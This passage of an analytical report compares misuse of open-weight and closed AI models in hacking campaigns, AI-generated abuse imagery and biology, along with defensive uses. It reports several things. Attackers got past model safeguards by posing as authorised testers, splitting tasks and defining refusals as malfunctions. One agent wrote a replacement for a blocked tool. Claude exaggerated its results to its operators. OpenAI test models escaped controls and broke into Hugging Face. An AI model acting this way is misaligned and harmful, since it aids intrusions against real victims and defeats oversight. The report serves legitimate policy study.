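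In a session from May, the researchers found only one instruction from the hacker, given at the start. The agent looked for computers with a recently published flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent then surveyed ten families of products and chose a more popular program, with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three with the flaw it wanted, but their settings blocked the attack too. It scanned more than 50 others without success and did not break into any computers during the session.

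The confirmed breaches came from the hacker's separate work with ordinary scripts. The hacker took data from three organisations, ran commands on 11 other systems, and returned to one target, a Malaysian government body, over several days. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that Unit 42 also wrote that it could confirm only three successes in the whole operation, and did not reconcile the two counts. The true number may be higher than either, because the hacker had deleted a list of further targets.

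The figure of 460 includes manual attempts as well as the agent's. Unit 42 credits the agent with "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", which seems generous, since a person with a simple script could check 40 servers in an afternoon. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, was more restrained in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, saying, "Overall, they weren't very successful."

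A campaign later that summer was much more successful. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November, describes a group that the researchers call CL-STA-1238. In August and September the group ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained unauthorised access to, or took data from, ten of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. Seven of the targets were makers of semiconductors or other advanced products, or their suppliers; three worked in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. The attackers' logs recorded access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union.

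Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran the whole campaign. It has moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence and that the group had links to China. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the researchers could not match every operation to a particular target, so the 19 organisations are a minimum.

The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal into Cairn, an open-source harness. Cairn has the model review what it has established, choose one action, carry it out and record the result, then repeat the cycle. Of the 25 operations, GLM-5.2 ran 13, DeepSeek V4 Flash eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro four. The shortest took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. The attackers seem to have compared the models, since they switched to Pro for targets that Flash had failed to breach.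 They did not leave everything to the software, since one task came with passwords and other information that somebody had gathered beforehand.

The attackers told the models that all the work was authorised security testing, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. CAISI had reported in July that GLM-5.2 would help with attacks if the user didn't mention a criminal purpose. The attackers relied on this weakness, whether or not they had read the report. The campaign ended less than four months after GLM-5.2 was released.

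On 8 November a group called Malbear Labs published research on a third campaign, which it named Operation Snowball. A custom agent running on DeepSeek Flash had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August. The operator chose the target, declared three machines off-limits and otherwise mostly sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to.

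The operator had given the model very long instructions that defined any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals. The instructions also set up the attack as a game. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that the agent awarded itself points for each system it entered and had 3,725 points when Malbear found it.

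Malbear's transcripts show the agent extracting passwords, encryption keys and a healthcare organisation's user directory. The agent also reported that it had reached millions of patient records. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear does not say whether it checked this with any victim, or whether all 13 organisations were breached. Malbear thought the operator was probably of Chinese origin but did not link the campaign to a state.

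### A closed model in the same role

A year earlier, attackers had used a closed model in much the same way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, which the company believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

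It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers picked the targets and stepped in at a few important points, such as to approve an attack or decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the attackers worked for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got round the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. A year later, CL-STA-1238 made much the same claim to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek.

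Keeping the weights private therefore did not prevent the campaign, but it helped Anthropic respond. The volume of activity eventually triggered the company's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It then improved its filters and published what it had learned. It could have done very little of this if the attackers had been running a downloaded model.

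This advantage has limits. Some of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stopped the group, and people banned from Claude can move to another model. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude.

Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. This slowed the attackers down because they had to check everything. It is also a reason to be cautious about the patient records in Operation Snowball, because they appear in the agent's own reports. DeepSeek Flash may be more truthful than Claude was in 2025, but that is not a safe assumption.

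### Where the models ran

Another campaign is weak evidence that attackers may run these models on their own servers. On 17 October 2026 Vapor Panda, a hacking group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, began using a harness called ARTEX. Over 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but sent some work to a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.

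The table gives the answers to the three questions for this campaign and the four described above.

| Campaign | Where did the model run? | Had a closed model refused the work, or done it? | What did AI change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai hacker (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek's hosted service | OpenAI's safeguards refused some requests, but its models may have helped with the manual attacks | Sped up the search for targets, without a breach |
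| CL-STA-1238 (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4) | Not known | Not known | How many targets one person or a small team could attack |
| Operation Snowball (DeepSeek Flash) | Not known | Not known | Probably how much one person could do |
| Vapor Panda (mostly DeepSeek) | Not known, possibly the group's own servers | Not known | Speed and number of targets |
| GTG-1002 (Claude) | Anthropic's hosted service | Claude did it | Speed and number of targets |

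Only the Zhuhai case clearly shows whether an attack using an open-weight model depended on the weights being public. It did not, because the hacker sent requests directly to DeepSeek's own service, and a closed model with an equally lax host would have worked as well. The case therefore does not support the argument against publishing weights. DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account, but there is no sign that it did.

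Open release may still be indirectly connected to such intrusions. A company that has published its weights has less reason to police its own service, because a customer it bans can download the same model or rent it elsewhere.

In the CL-STA-1238 and Snowball cases, it is not known whether the attackers used the developer's service, another company's servers or their own. The difference matters because the last two are possible only when the weights are public. In both cases the attackers used written instructions to get the model to comply, although with a private copy they could have started from one of the thousands of versions whose refusals other people had already removed. This suggests that they used a hosted service, but only weakly, because Cairn's standard instructions already tell any model never to refuse.

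Vapor Panda may have saved money by running AI models itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The group's agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens of text during a single intrusion, which would be expensive to buy from a host. This is an inference from the likely cost, and nobody has reported finding the servers.

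Once released, a harness is as hard to recall as model weights. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports.

### Whether closed models would have refused

The Zhuhai hacker had also set up OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools, and reached them through an intermediary that made the traffic harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After further attempts, and before Unit 42 had shared its findings, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes belonged to the hacker. Claude Code's records contained only connection tests and similar routine requests.

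Unit 42 concludes that such controls probably drove the hacker towards DeepSeek. This is plausible, but a person in Zhuhai may also have found a Chinese service cheaper and easier to pay for. Despite the refusals, OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent that runs on a closed model, may have contributed to the only attacks that worked. The hacker had given Codex full access to the folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". The chat logs have not survived, so nobody can tell whether Codex helped.

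Other attackers combine the two kinds of model. The security company Deepwatch summarises a campaign against governments and businesses in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. Analysts attributed the campaign with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. In another case, a company that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT while trying to decrypt messages stolen from a Western think tank, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*.

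Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, told the newspaper that hackers badly want Western models but have to work much harder to get past their safeguards. He thought they chose DeepSeek because it was fairly powerful and its safeguards were weak. This evidence suggests that the safeguards on closed models make attacks slower and riskier but do not always prevent them.

The release of GLM-5.2 is harder to blame for what CL-STA-1238 did because a closed model with similar hacking ability was already available. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in this respect to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. If the group could have deceived Opus 4.6, as GTG-1002 had deceived an earlier Claude, GLM-5.2 gave it little that it could not already get, but the open model made a large difference if Anthropic would have caught the group within a day. The published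 accounts contain no evidence that the group tried to deceive Opus 4.6.

The attackers also don't necessarily choose the most capable open model. TeamT5's researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run. K3's size may therefore have deterred these attackers more than its safeguards did, though this protection will weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

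### More targets or new abilities

Most of the investigators think AI has mainly increased the number of attacks. Unit 42 found that CL-STA-1238's agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and flaws that had been public for years. Unit 42 thinks AI raised the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said much the same about Vapor Panda, whose methods defenders can still detect.

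The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays a CyberScoop interview in which Meyers said that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At those rates, an agent issues as many commands in an hour as a person does in about 37 hours. Many of the agent's commands may be pointless, but the attacker loses little by letting it try them.

A low success rate matters less at that speed. In October the security firm NorForge found more than 20 Cairn control panels exposed on the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). One group of users had started more than 1,100 attack projects, and about one task in ten across all the panels reached its goal. If that group's projects succeeded at the same rate, about 110 of them would have worked. A hacker working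 by hand who succeeded half the time would need about 220 attempts to match that.

However, it is unclear how often the agents succeed. CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had been active inside nine organisations, or under 5% of its targets. It also told CyberScoop that about 70% had either definitely been compromised or showed signs of it, an assessment it made with moderate confidence. Piazza said in the summer that most AI attacks his team saw were not very successful.

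In one reported case, AI did more than multiply familiar attacks. According to Amazon's security researchers, agents running on Cairn spent nearly a full day in September failing to break into the servers of a university in East Asia, then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. The operator had supplied only a list of addresses and a goal. The flaw was of a common type, and a skilled person could probably have found it, but few skilled people would have spent a day on that server. Help Net Security's summary of Amazon's findings does not include the model's name, so the case is better evidence about agents than about open weights.

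Whether AI gives attackers new abilities depends partly on how skilled they already are, and experts also disagree about that. Meyers describes Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group, while Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence team called the same campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers. If Meyers is right, AI let experts work faster. The argument against releasing such models would be much stronger if Nambiar is right, because AI would then have let amateurs break into networks they could not have entered alone.

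An increase in the number of attacks can by itself change who is at risk. When each target took an expert several days, a small charity with weak passwords might escape because nobody had time to attack it. An attacker who can handle 19 organisations at once has less need to pass over such targets.

### What the record leaves out

Researchers learned of many of these attacks through the attackers' mistakes. The Zhuhai hacker's agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's instructions, target lists and access keys to the internet. Malbear found Operation Snowball in an unprotected directory during a routine search. Amazon found a Cairn control panel that required no password. CloudSEK, another security company, used an operator's home directory, which anyone could open, to reconstruct an agent's theft of passwords and cryptocurrency keys.

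CloudSEK also obtained a log from a campaign in which attackers used six AI tools and stole more than 50,000 passwords and other secrets from over 400 organisations, according to *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026). The log had 1.9 million lines but covered only ten days, and the campaign was probably still running when CloudSEK published its findings.

A careful attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no open directory or provider's log. The victim may notice the intrusion, and may even suspect an AI agent because the commands come so quickly, but usually cannot tell which model wrote them. TeamT5's researchers, who study such attacks professionally, said they could not always identify the model either.

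Misuse of closed models is easier to document because the provider has logs and may publish its findings. An index of threat research lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. No comparable source covers people who run DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 privately.

The public record could misrepresent how common each kind of misuse is. Suppose that 100 groups misuse closed models and another 100 misuse downloaded models in private. If providers catch and report 60 of the first 100, and five of the second 100 are discovered because they left a server open, misuse of closed models will look 12 times as common, although the two are equally common. The real proportions are unknown, so the shortage of proven cases with downloaded weights neither proves that such misuse is rare nor shows that many cases are hidden.

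The bias also affects what people believe about attackers' skill. Someone who leaves a control panel open to the internet is probably not the most skilled attacker using Cairn. Researchers are least likely to catch more competent attackers, who may succeed more often than the published cases suggest. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in most of October, but better detection could explain some of that rise.

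DeepSeek and Z.ai could report misuse of their own hosted services, as Anthropic does. These reports would show how many attackers use their models through these services, but would not cover attackers who download the models.

Most of the investigators also sell products or services for defending against intrusions. Unit 42's page on CL-STA-1238 lists 13 of Palo Alto Networks' products and services above the first line of the report. CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda attacks included installing security software such as its own Falcon sensor, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Anthropic, which sells AI, ends its account of GTG-1002 by recommending AI for defence. One exception is Malbear Labs, which Știrile ProTV describes as a non-profit.

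These companies benefit when customers are alarmed, so their claims about speed and scale deserve more suspicion than their reports of failure. Unit 42 did not make its products easier to sell by reporting that the Zhuhai hacker's agent had not broken into anything, or by saying that regular patching and good password habits still work against groups like CL-STA-1238.

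## Misuse after release: sexual abuse images and biological weapons

Researchers who study computer intrusions often can't tell where the attacker's model ran, so they can't tell whether publishing its weights made a difference. The evidence is clearer for AI-generated sexual images of children, because offenders tell one another why they prefer models they can download, and analysts find thousands of the images each year. For biological weapons, there seems to be no publicly known attack in which an open-weight model helped, but a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

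### Abuse images of children

The most regular counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of these videos were in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Of the illegal AI-generated images for which analysts recorded the child's sex, 97% showed girls.

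The number of still images has kept rising. Analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is about 1,050 a month, up from about 375.

These figures count only what analysts find, not everything offenders make. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the video total depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports, so finding one busy forum could raise it considerably. Still, a rise from 13 to 3,443 is hard to explain by better searching alone. Many more openly released video models became available in 2025, according to the same page. The timing suggests that these models contributed to the rise but doesn't prove it, because hosted video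 generators were also available.

AI-generated material is still a small part of the problem. The organisation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).

### Why these offenders download their models

The Internet Watch Foundation calls openly released models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate sexual abuse images, partly because nobody screens their requests. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, because the provider might keep records that identify them.

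This is better evidence about motive than anything in the intrusion cases. Unlike the hacker in Zhuhai, who used DeepSeek's hosted service, the forum members want to avoid hosted services altogether, which requires having a model's weights.

Offenders also customise the models. In December 2025 analysts found 202 customised models on one forum, including some that produced likenesses of known victims. One woman, whom the organisation calls Olivia, suffered abuse between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders can download models that others trained on pictures of her abuse, so the synthetic images these models produce have a real victim.

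Forum members are probably more careful than most people who make these images. In South Korea in 2024, people circulated thousands of fake sexual images through Telegram groups that covered more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate can use an app that requires no technical skill, and may not know whether it runs on an open or a closed model.

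The published totals therefore can't be divided into images from open models and images from closed ones. A file sometimes contains a record of the software that produced it, but offenders can delete that record.

Outside review also helps less with this problem than with other faults. Producing such an image is a crime in Britain even if it is entirely synthetic, so an ordinary researcher can't safely test whether a model will make one. The British government has moved to let designated bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, run these tests. Publishing the weights gives offenders a private copy without adding many people who can lawfully test the model.

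### Models made to depict real people

Adults are also targets. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) studied customised image models that anyone could download from Hugging Face or Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Most were small add-on files that teach an existing model to draw a particular person. The researchers examined the models' names, labels and descriptions but, for ethical reasons, did not generate any images.

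They collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, almost all of them for making realistic pictures of a named person. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The researchers then labelled by hand a separate set of 15,349 models based on two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They judged that about 2,080 of these were for depicting real people, and that 96% of those 2,080 depicted women. They found no sign that any of the women had consented.

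The study does not show how many sexual images people made. Some of the downloads were surely for harmless pictures. Only about 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had the tag "nude". But Civitai bans sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders have a reason to choose milder tags. The count also leaves out models that people share privately.

Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its pages but did not clearly forbid the models themselves. Hugging Face forbade publishing content about people without their consent, yet the researchers found nearly 200 such models there. Both sites could do more. About half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model to Civitai had uploaded only one. The other 1,400 or so had uploaded 96% of the models, so banning those people would greatly reduce the supply of new models.

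A model repository can enforce a rule it takes seriously. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making realistic pictures of children, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for generating child abuse material. Repositories can therefore keep such models away from casual users, but they can't control what people share on dark-web forums.

### The copies released in 2022

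People made fake nude pictures with Photoshop long before generative AI, but this took skill and they had to make each picture separately. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download and customise. The first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai that November, the month the site opened.

Later releases did not reverse the trend. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs published Flux, which produced better pictures and was cheaper to customise. The number of new "Celebrity" models jumped that month, and by December people were uploading almost 2,400 a month. About 44% of the Flux add-ons uploaded to Civitai that month were made to depict real people. Someone could make an add-on with as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

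A developer could leave sexual images out of the training data for its next model, as some developers of language models do with dangerous biology. This would make the new model less useful for abuse, although users might restore the ability with further training. It would not affect the copies of earlier models already on people's computers. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote their paper, more than two years after Stable Diffusion came out, version 1.5 was still getting over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

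Most of those downloads were probably for ordinary purposes, since only about 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants in the study were for depicting real people. An illustrator and someone who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend have the same good reasons to keep using the old version, which is free, runs on modest hardware and has many add-ons.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images. The millions of downloads support that judgement, because the company running a closed service could have refused the requests.

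### Grok

That chance does little good if the host doesn't take it. In January 2026 there was an outcry because users of X could use its chatbot Grok to sexualize photographs of women and children. According to The Independent, X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of people in revealing clothes, and would block users from generating such images of real people in countries where the images are illegal. Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed the limits but continued its investigation into what had gone wrong.

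Everyone who misused Grok in this way did so through a service its owner controlled, not by running its weights themselves, and the owner could have refused such requests from the first day. Keeping a model closed therefore does not prevent this kind of abuse.

However, Grok's owner could change it for all users within days of the outcry, and a regulator had a company to investigate. The people who misused Grok were probably different from those on the forums that ban it. They either didn't expect anyone to trace them or didn't think they were doing anything serious. Better safeguards on hosted services would stop many of these users, but would hardly affect offenders who already run their own models.

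### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can't count attacks with biological weapons, so they have tried to measure whether AI makes people more capable of carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public experiment. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. The participants worked alone, without instructions or a teacher.

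The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those with the models found them less useful at the end of the trial than near the beginning.

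Other results gave some evidence that the models helped. People who had them did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before giving up. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or helped them a good deal. The researchers decided on the pooled analysis only after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

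So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with models had completed them, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

A modest effect could still matter if millions of people have the model. In the earlier example, the chance that a million users included at least one dangerous person was 63%. If the model meant that 1.4 times as many willing people were able to carry out an attack, the chance would rise to 75%. At 2.62 times as many, it would be 93%. These figures are only illustrative. The trial did not measure anyone's ability to carry out an attack, which would also require obtaining dangerous material, avoiding the police and spreading the disease.

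The participants also differed from the people critics of open release fear most. Most were undergraduates, and they had a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone extremist would lack. But a committed group could work for years instead of eight weeks and recruit someone with training.

The trial tested closed models, but its result is also relevant to open ones. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds for biology, the open-weight models of mid-2026 were about as capable as the models in the trial. Switching off the classifiers also made the test more like using a downloaded model. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about what novices could do with the open models of that time, but not about what they could do with later ones.

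### Tests of knowledge

Some newer models readily share sensitive knowledge, as CAISI found when it asked GLM-5.2 about biology. In September, Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, got around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 after a week's work. According to CBS News, Mindgard said the model then produced dangerous information on subjects including biological weapons, and that Moonshot had not replied to its warning.

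Neither result shows that the answers would work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests at the time of their trial, yet novices who used them did little better than those who didn't. This was partly because the models often got more specialised questions wrong, and novices have trouble spotting such errors. A model that made fewer of them might help novices much more, so the trial's result could soon be out of date. A new trial would be more informative than another written test, but it would take months, and the models tested would be older by the time the results came out.

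### What Anthropic could see

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on the misuse of its models that included five cases of biological research by working scientists. The same research can lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying it can't "assert that they intended harm."

*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application called the researchers civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary platform that automatically sent requests to more permissive models whenever Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts,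 but the operator later returned under new identities.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the researcher from using its most capable models, but not weaker ones. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 research efforts that might be concerning, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Many may have been entirely legitimate.

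Anthropic could find these people only because they used its servers. There is no reason to think that scientists doing this kind of work use only closed models, so the lack of similar reports about open models is no evidence that they aren't used this way.

The cases also involve a different danger from the one the trial examined. Hong and colleagues tested whether a model could turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. The Anthropic users in these cases were already competent, and the model saved them time on planning, analysis and writing. The staff of a state weapons programme would also be competent already. A model could therefore speed up experts' work even if the next trial finds that novices gain nothing.

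### How little a clean record proves

When a harm is common, changes in it show up quickly. People uploaded enough image models each month for Hawkins and colleagues to see a jump in uploads when Flux came out. With better records of which model made each image, similar counts could show whether open models lead to more abuse than closed ones.

Researchers have almost no cases of a rare disaster to count. Suppose open-weight models create a fixed chance of a serious biological attack each year. The table shows the probability of no attack over two years, roughly the time since DeepSeek released R1, and over twenty years.

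| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of two years without one | Chance of twenty years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 82% |
| 10% | 81% | 12% |
| 30% | 49% | Less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | Nearly 0% |

If the risk of an incident were 1% a year, two years without one would be expected, but they would also happen about half the time if the risk were 30%. Someone who initially thought these two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by two to one. That is some evidence of safety, and critics of open release shouldn't ignore it, but it is much weaker than the evidence needed to approve a new vaccine.

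Because models keep changing, twenty years without a known attack would be far less reassuring than if they stayed the same. A lack of known attacks using R1 would be weak evidence about the safety of a later model that makes fewer mistakes in the laboratory. Also, if someone tried to produce a virus with a downloaded model and gave up, probably nobody else would know, although such near misses would be the best warning that attackers were getting closer.

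For these reasons, the absence of attacks is a better argument for leaving old models available than for releasing new ones. GPT-2 has gone seven years without a recorded attack, but Kimi K3 has gone only about four months.

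## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to an OpenAI technical report. The models then broke into Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to work out what they had done. Supporters of open release often cite Hugging Face's response.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

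Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff first sent the attack logs to leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The Stack noted that the company also benefited from running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, because the attackers' data stayed there.

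Sherman (2026) observed in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that American models had attacked an American company and a Chinese model had helped defend it. A ban on Chinese open-weight models, which the US government was reportedly considering that month, would have taken away the tool that worked.

The case is good evidence that defenders need models that do not refuse them, but much weaker evidence that only public weights can supply such models, because a host can also relax its safeguards for customers it has checked. Lawfare describes an OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which customers who prove that they are legitimate defenders meet fewer refusals, and some get special versions with stronger hacking skills. After the incident, David Sacks, the White House adviser, saw no reason for American models to refuse tasks that Chinese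 models perform, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But if American developers relaxed their safeguards for everybody, attackers would benefit too.

Vetted access also has drawbacks. A defender has to apply before the attack, and somebody else decides who qualifies. Lawfare reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos, the company's most capable hacking model at the time. Even a vetted customer has to send its evidence, including stolen passwords, to another company's servers. So a downloaded model was probably the better tool for Hugging Face that week.

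For finding new flaws, however, the most impressive results have come from closed models. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to selected customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI models had missed when they searched the same code, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated all of them as high severity and has already fixed many.

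In April Anthropic gave 13 large American firms a preview version of Mythos through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a paper that gives a rough estimate of the benefit of this early access by comparing these firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% against 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. However, Anthropic had picked the 13 firms, and the number of disclosed flaws does not measure how many attacks were prevented.

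Critics object that this approach leaves out nearly everyone else. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give ordinary defenders the same class of tools available to attackers. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but hospitals and small software projects are still unlikely to be among the next 13 firms included.

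### How far open-weight models trail

If defenders get the best closed models first, they have time to find and fix flaws in their systems before an equally capable open model appears. That period is the capability lag, which Britain's AISI measured for hacking in July 2026.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a range of closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each task. Among the closed models, GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and V4 Pro scored closest to Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

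AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks. The best known has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps in the right order. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded from these results that leading open models trail by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured in 2025.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The simulated networks had no defenders, and there were too few of them for AISI to rely much on the result. V4 Pro did worse on them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when new. V4 Pro's lag in that test was therefore longer than the headline range. However, AISI did not tune the open models for the tasks, as an attacker might. It also warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview, which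 was a much bigger advance than the models before it.

Other organisations have made their own estimates. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on hacking and to the older GPT-5.2 on overall ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch researcher Alexander Barry used a hacking-only version of the index. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research compared models by how long their hacking tasks would take a person.

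| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
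| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Hacking | 5.7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well on the size of the lag, but CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking than for other abilities, while Epoch AI found a longer one. The choice of benchmarks evidently affects the results, and five months is a reasonable round figure for hacking.

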